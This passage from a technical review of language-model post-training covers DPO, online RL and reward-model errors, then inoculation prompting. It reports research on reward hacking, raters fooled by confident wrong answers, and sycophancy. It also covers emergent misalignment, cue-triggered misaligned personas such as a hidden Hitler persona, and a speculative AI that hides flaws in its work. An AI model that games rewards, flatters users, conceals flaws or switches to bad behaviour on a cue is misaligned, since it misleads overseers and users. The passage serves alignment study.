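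*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly answers this objection. Its method, MaxRL, maximises the logarithm of the success rate on each problem. The gradient of that objective is the average gradient over successful attempts, so MaxRL is success conditioning with fresh data after every step. For N attempts with K successes, REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successes and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. With enough attempts, this change multiplies the weight of a problem that the model solves 1% of the time by 50, relative to one that it solves half the time. In the paper's experiments, MaxRL gave a better balance than GRPO between success on one attempt and success over many, and it used repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently.

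### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim for RLHF's target with supervised learning alone. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the rearranged formula r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses. Putting the rest into the preference formula gives a loss that contains no reward model:

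L(π) = − log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the response that people preferred, y₋ is the one they rejected, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose 75% of people prefer one response to another, which is odds of three to one. With β = 1, the average loss is lowest when training has tripled the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. With β = 0.5, the ratio has to rise ninefold. The developer can therefore still use β to adjust how strongly training favours the preferred response, but has to set it before training.

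Like conditional cloning, DPO can learn from a fixed collection of good and bad responses. But it uses the bad ones only to train the model away from them, and it produces a single policy with no label for the user to change. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as RLHF with PPO. It remains a cheaper alternative to online training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents by scoring several attempts at each task, pairing the two best with the two worst, and running DPO on about 21,000 such pairs.

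### Why online reinforcement learning became dominant

DPO makes it possible to test the value of fresh data without changing the loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the responses. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model:

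| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, generator never updated | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. They didn't have to be completely fresh, since updating the generator every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) supports this theoretically, proving an exponential gap in the data needed between learning from the current policy's responses and any method that samples only from the base policy.

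Filtering also benefits from fresh data, as Chaudhry showed with repeated rounds. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on successful samples was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They attribute GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts for which every response was wrong.

Fresh responses are useful only if the scores stay reliable as the model changes. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described reward models as "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that developers could not run RLHF for long before the model learned to game the reward, and that nobody had convincingly achieved large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards in an open domain.

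Answer checkers removed much of that obstacle for mathematics and programming. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies choosing checkable rewards over RLHF on the grounds that every training prompt has an unambiguous test, so no reward model's noise can dominate training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (May 2026) describes reinforcement learning with such rewards as the dominant way to train reasoning models. Conditioning can use the same checkers, but online training benefits more from them because it keeps testing the model's latest behaviour.

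### Success conditioning in current pipelines

Success conditioning is still used in these pipelines, mostly as rejection sampling fine-tuning, which needs no label because it keeps only successes. In DeepSeek-R1, this step helps to stabilise reinforcement learning. Russo also identifies it in the post-training of Meta's Llama models.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes a recent version of the DeepSeek approach. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled four solutions to each question and filtered them for correctness and other qualities, which left about a million examples. They retrained the model on these examples from its clean pretraining checkpoint, then began a second stage of reinforcement learning from the result. They did this because reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning,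 but using it to extend that reasoning to many more questions would have taken a lot of compute.

Filtering can also come before reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about the weather, tries rejection sampling alone, reinforcement learning alone, and rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling keeps only attempts that earn full marks and call the tool the question requires. It keeps at most two per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer turns. A four-billion-parameter model met both requirements 31.7% of the time and a 27-billion-parameter model 55.0% of the time, so the smaller model had fewer successes to imitate.

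## Flawed labels and the bad behaviour a conditioned model keeps

The scores behind the targets in the previous section can be wrong. A reward model can overrate a response and a person can approve a wrong answer, so conditioning on a high score may select the scorer's mistakes along with good text, even when luck in the environment plays no part. With better scores, a conditioned model would still learn the bad behaviour in its data and could still produce it.

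### What a high score selects

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a response's score U as its true quality V plus an error X. Suppose V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among responses with score u, the probability of quality v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/2) ∝ exp(−(v − u/2)²)

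The expected quality is therefore u/2, and the rest of the score is error. If the error has four times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is only u/5. In both cases, asking for a higher score still gives better responses on average.

This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The table compares normally distributed error with error from a common heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Quality is normally distributed in both columns.

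| Requested score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

A response can score 10 only if it is extraordinarily good or the scorer made a very large error. When the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, such errors are far more common than extraordinary responses, so most responses that score 10 are ordinary ones that the scorer badly overrated.

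Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, expected quality returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough, as with normally distributed error, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

RLHF has the same weakness, and its KL penalty does not remove it. Suppose scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution above, and a policy produces a response scoring over 10,000 once in a thousand attempts. The policy's average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02.

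Thin tails do not help if the size of the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. Among responses that score at least 6, mediocre ones then outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. However high the threshold, the expected quality does not rise above 1. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better mediocre responses need less error to pass.)

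To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model had a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ of writing it. These results suggest that the errors have thin tails too. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality, because earlier experiments found that true quality can fall as a policy optimises against a reward model.

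### Raters who can be fooled

Human approval gives a simple example of error that depends on the response. Suppose a model's answers fall into three groups, and raters approve of some wrong answers because they sound confident:

| Answer | Share before conditioning | Approval rate | Share after conditioning on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 90% | 69% |
| Wrong but confident | 20% | 60% | 23% |
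| Wrong and hesitant | 40% | 10% | 8% |

Conditioning nearly halves the number of wrong answers, but three quarters of those that remain are confident, up from a third, which makes them harder to notice. Further rounds would keep improving accuracy here, because raters approve of correct answers most often. On questions where a wrong answer is more convincing than the right one, each round would make the model less accurate, because it learns to give the answers raters approve of, whether or not they are true.

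### Quantilizers

One response to an unreliable score is to limit how strongly it can affect behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score, and chooses at random from the top fraction q.

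With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so if each action does some hidden harm, the expected harm rises at most tenfold. With q = 0.01, the limit is a hundredfold. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit, because that action may be very rare in the trusted distribution.

Conditioning has a similar guarantee. If a fraction p of the responses to a prompt have the label, conditioning on that label multiplies any response's probability by at most 1/p, so the expected harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/p. With Quark's token for the top fifth of responses, expected harm can be at most about five times its level in the current pool, if the network learns the labels perfectly. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, which was far above the scores of nearly all their training responses, so the guarantee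 gave no useful limit.

According to *When to use quantilization*, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any strategy that multiplies no action's probability under the trusted distribution by more than 1/q. The argument for using one assumes that hidden effects can make an action much worse than its score suggests, but not better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitating the trusted distribution is the only strategy with a guarantee. If the possible hidden loss is small and bounded, choosing the highest-scoring action may be better.

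The limit is also relative to the risk already in the trusted distribution. If one response in a thousand is seriously harmful, up to a tenth of the top 1% could be too. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repeated choices call for caution partly because the limits multiply. Choosing from the top tenth at each of three steps can make a particular sequence a thousand times as likely. For text, it is therefore safer to apply the limit to whole responses than to each token.

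If the highest scores are mostly errors, excluding them as well can help. A comment in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* says this can be the best strategy when the score becomes unreliable quickly enough. In the heavy-tailed example, accepting every response with a score of at least 3 gives an expected quality of 0.90, while asking for exactly 3 gives 1.00. Requesting an exact score therefore has a small advantage over accepting a top fraction, but only if the user knows where the score stops being reliable.

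### Labels as evidence about the author

A label also carries information about who might have written a text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and others, considers models that predict text by inferring what produced it. Asking such a model for exceptionally good work may make it predict the work of an unusual author, such as another AI system with harmful goals.

Suppose people wrote 99% of a collection of research papers and AI systems wrote 1%. Of the human papers, 5% score 9 and 0.01% score 10. Of the AI papers, 20% score 9 and 5% score 10. By Bayes' rule, a paper that scores 9 has a 4% chance of being by an AI, while one that scores 10 has an 83% chance. Asking for a 10 instead of a 9 therefore changes the likely author from a person to an AI. If that AI would hide a flaw in its work, an accurate prediction of its paper could include the flaw. Asking for quality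 that people regularly achieve reduces this risk.

The full scenario is speculative, but models can infer an author from small clues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The dataset never named Hitler, and only the questions for those 90 answers asked for a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The format had become a label for Hitler as the author.

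### Who can ask for the bad behaviour

A model that learns from bad examples can reproduce them when given the matching label. When Luo and colleagues conditioned a model on criticism, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell to 17.1%. The risk depends partly on who can set the label.

In a hosted product, the developer's software can add the good label to every prompt, reject any bad label from the user and, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, stop the model from generating the bad label. These protections work best if the label is a special token that users cannot type. RECAP's labels are ordinary text, so anyone who can write to the model's input could ask for "Advantage: negative". Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can choose any label.

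Blocking a label does not remove the behaviour, because other parts of the prompt can still elicit it, as Korbak and colleagues' adversarial tests showed. For instance, an abusive conversation is evidence that the next message will be abusive.

Deleting bad text before training would avoid the problem, but in Maini and colleagues' tests it made models comply with more harmful requests. One advantage of keeping the bad text is that a conditioned model can use its knowledge of it as a classifier:

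odds that text y is bad = (P(bad) / P(good)) · (π(y | bad) / π(y | good))

Suppose 5% of text is bad, and a sentence is 100 times as likely under the bad label as under the good one. The odds that the sentence is bad are then (0.05 / 0.95) × 100 = 5.3, or a probability of 84%. The model's knowledge of bad behaviour can therefore help filter its output, if the person running it chooses to use it that way.

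### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* uses a label to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait as its normal behaviour. Developers add a request for the trait to the training prompts, leave the responses unchanged, and remove the request at run time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published the idea in October 2025, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

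Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both traits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without the instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model mostly dropped the capitals and kept the Spanish once the instruction was removed.

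A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Let d be the share of training responses with the trait, and p the probability of the trait under the current prompt. Each step of ordinary training changes the log-odds of the trait by an amount proportional to

d − p

If every training response is in Spanish, d = 1. Without the instruction, p might be 0.02, so training pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength of d − p = 0.98. With the instruction, p might already be 0.95, which reduces the strength to 0.05. The same network handles prompts with and without the instruction, so a weaker push in training should also make the model less likely to answer in Spanish when the instruction is absent. Capital letters are still unlikely with the instruction, so the model learns to use them as usual.

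If an instruction makes the model behave worse than the data, d − p is negative and training reduces the trait. Similarly, in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, an online post, a member of the project says they now think the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad persona. The team had first thought that the instruction worked by permitting the bad behaviour, so that the model stayed obedient.

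Like conditional training, inoculation teaches the model a trait together with a label that explains it. But conditional training usually includes both examples labelled good and examples labelled bad. Inoculation can put the same instruction on every example, and the data then has no examples of how the model should behave without it. The reweighting formula covers only labels that appear in the data, so good behaviour at run time depends on how the model generalises to a prompt it was not trained on.

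Tan and colleagues also tested a version closer to conditional training, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made the model answer reliably in French.

The instruction has to describe the trait, but it can do so indirectly. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, although "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

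### Results with reward hacking and other unwanted traits

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on four unwanted behaviours, including *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. They trained a Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer, and added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions, the finished model wrote more correct programs than the starting model, even though every training example was a hack. Inoculation also reduced reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxic replies to Reddit posts.

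Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

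A model can agree with users less often without becoming more honest. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a similar task, in which users proposed wrong answers to mathematics problems. Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the model corrected the user's mistake in fewer than 0.6% of responses. It more often refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the mistake.

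Researchers have also used inoculation against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect on three datasets with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

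The most practically important test was a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others. Models that had learned reward hacking in realistic reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a training instruction that allowed reward hacking reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude. The tests did not include that instruction, so the figures do not measure how the models behave when a prompt resembles it.

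Anthropic got this result with *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated under the instruction. When the researchers instead added the instruction to finished attempts and fine-tuned the model on them, misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions work well in on-policy reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning has needed specific ones. This is probably because on-policy responses already fit the model's interpretation of the instruction. A recorded response may contain a kind of misbehaviour that a general instruction makes no more likely, so the model still has to learn it from training.

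### How the separation leaks

An inoculated model can show the unwanted trait again when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example in the Hitler dataset. Without an added instruction at run time, four of ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three more did so at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction, the rate was nearly 100%, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation.

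Other instructions also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. When asked to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation instruction, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar instructions brought it back.

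Dubiński and colleagues also examined why Anthropic's method might leak less. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that asked for wrong answers. When the same instruction was later paired with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's responses, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the original set-up and 3.1% when the training responses included written reasoning. The reasoning may help by explaining that the user asked for each wrong answer. Neither change removed the problem, and training Qwen3-32B on its own responses did not help.

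These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how much leakage remains after Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may also be easier to separate from general misalignment, because it is less harmful than the behaviour in their datasets.

The same kind of leakage can occur when nobody adds a label. Any feature that distinguishes bad examples from good ones can act as one:

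| Training data | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat (GPT-4.1) | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

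The row for fish recipes comes from one question, while the others average eight. In each case, a standard test would have missed most of the problem. A developer who doesn't know which bad examples are in the data is unlikely to guess the cue.

Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse deliberately. Wichers and colleagues found that, after inoculation, two of six models showed more of the unwanted behaviour when prompted for it. One of those models, Qwen 2.5, also became more likely to follow other harmful instructions. The researchers suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

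Some of the apparent protection may come from the change of prompt alone. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite evidence that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits the developer wants. The description of the trait still seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that relevant instructions protected better than placebo instructions, and that some protection remained when the instruction was present at run time.

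### Removing the label with the behaviour

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a part of the model that the developer can delete. They use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Keep that adapter fixed while a second adapter trains on data that contain both the wanted and unwanted traits.
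3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

During the second step, the first adapter already makes the unwanted trait likely, so training puts little pressure on the second adapter to learn it. The first adapter serves as the training label and is then deleted, so no user can request the trait by repeating the label.

Using an adapter also works for traits that an instruction cannot produce. In one test, the training data were French answers written in a cipher that the starting model could not use. With an adapter for the cipher, the finished model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. When inoculation prompting was used instead, the model still learned the cipher.

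Riché and colleagues then checked three set-ups where inoculation prompting had left cues that bring back the unwanted trait. They found no such cues added by the basic adapter method. An automated search through conversations with the models also found no new cues, although they call this weak evidence.

The basic method also suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjusted the adapters' strength during training preserved more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and brought back some of the hidden cues. Across the nine set-ups, the adapter methods had the best observed balance between the two traits, but the results were too uncertain to show how much better they were.
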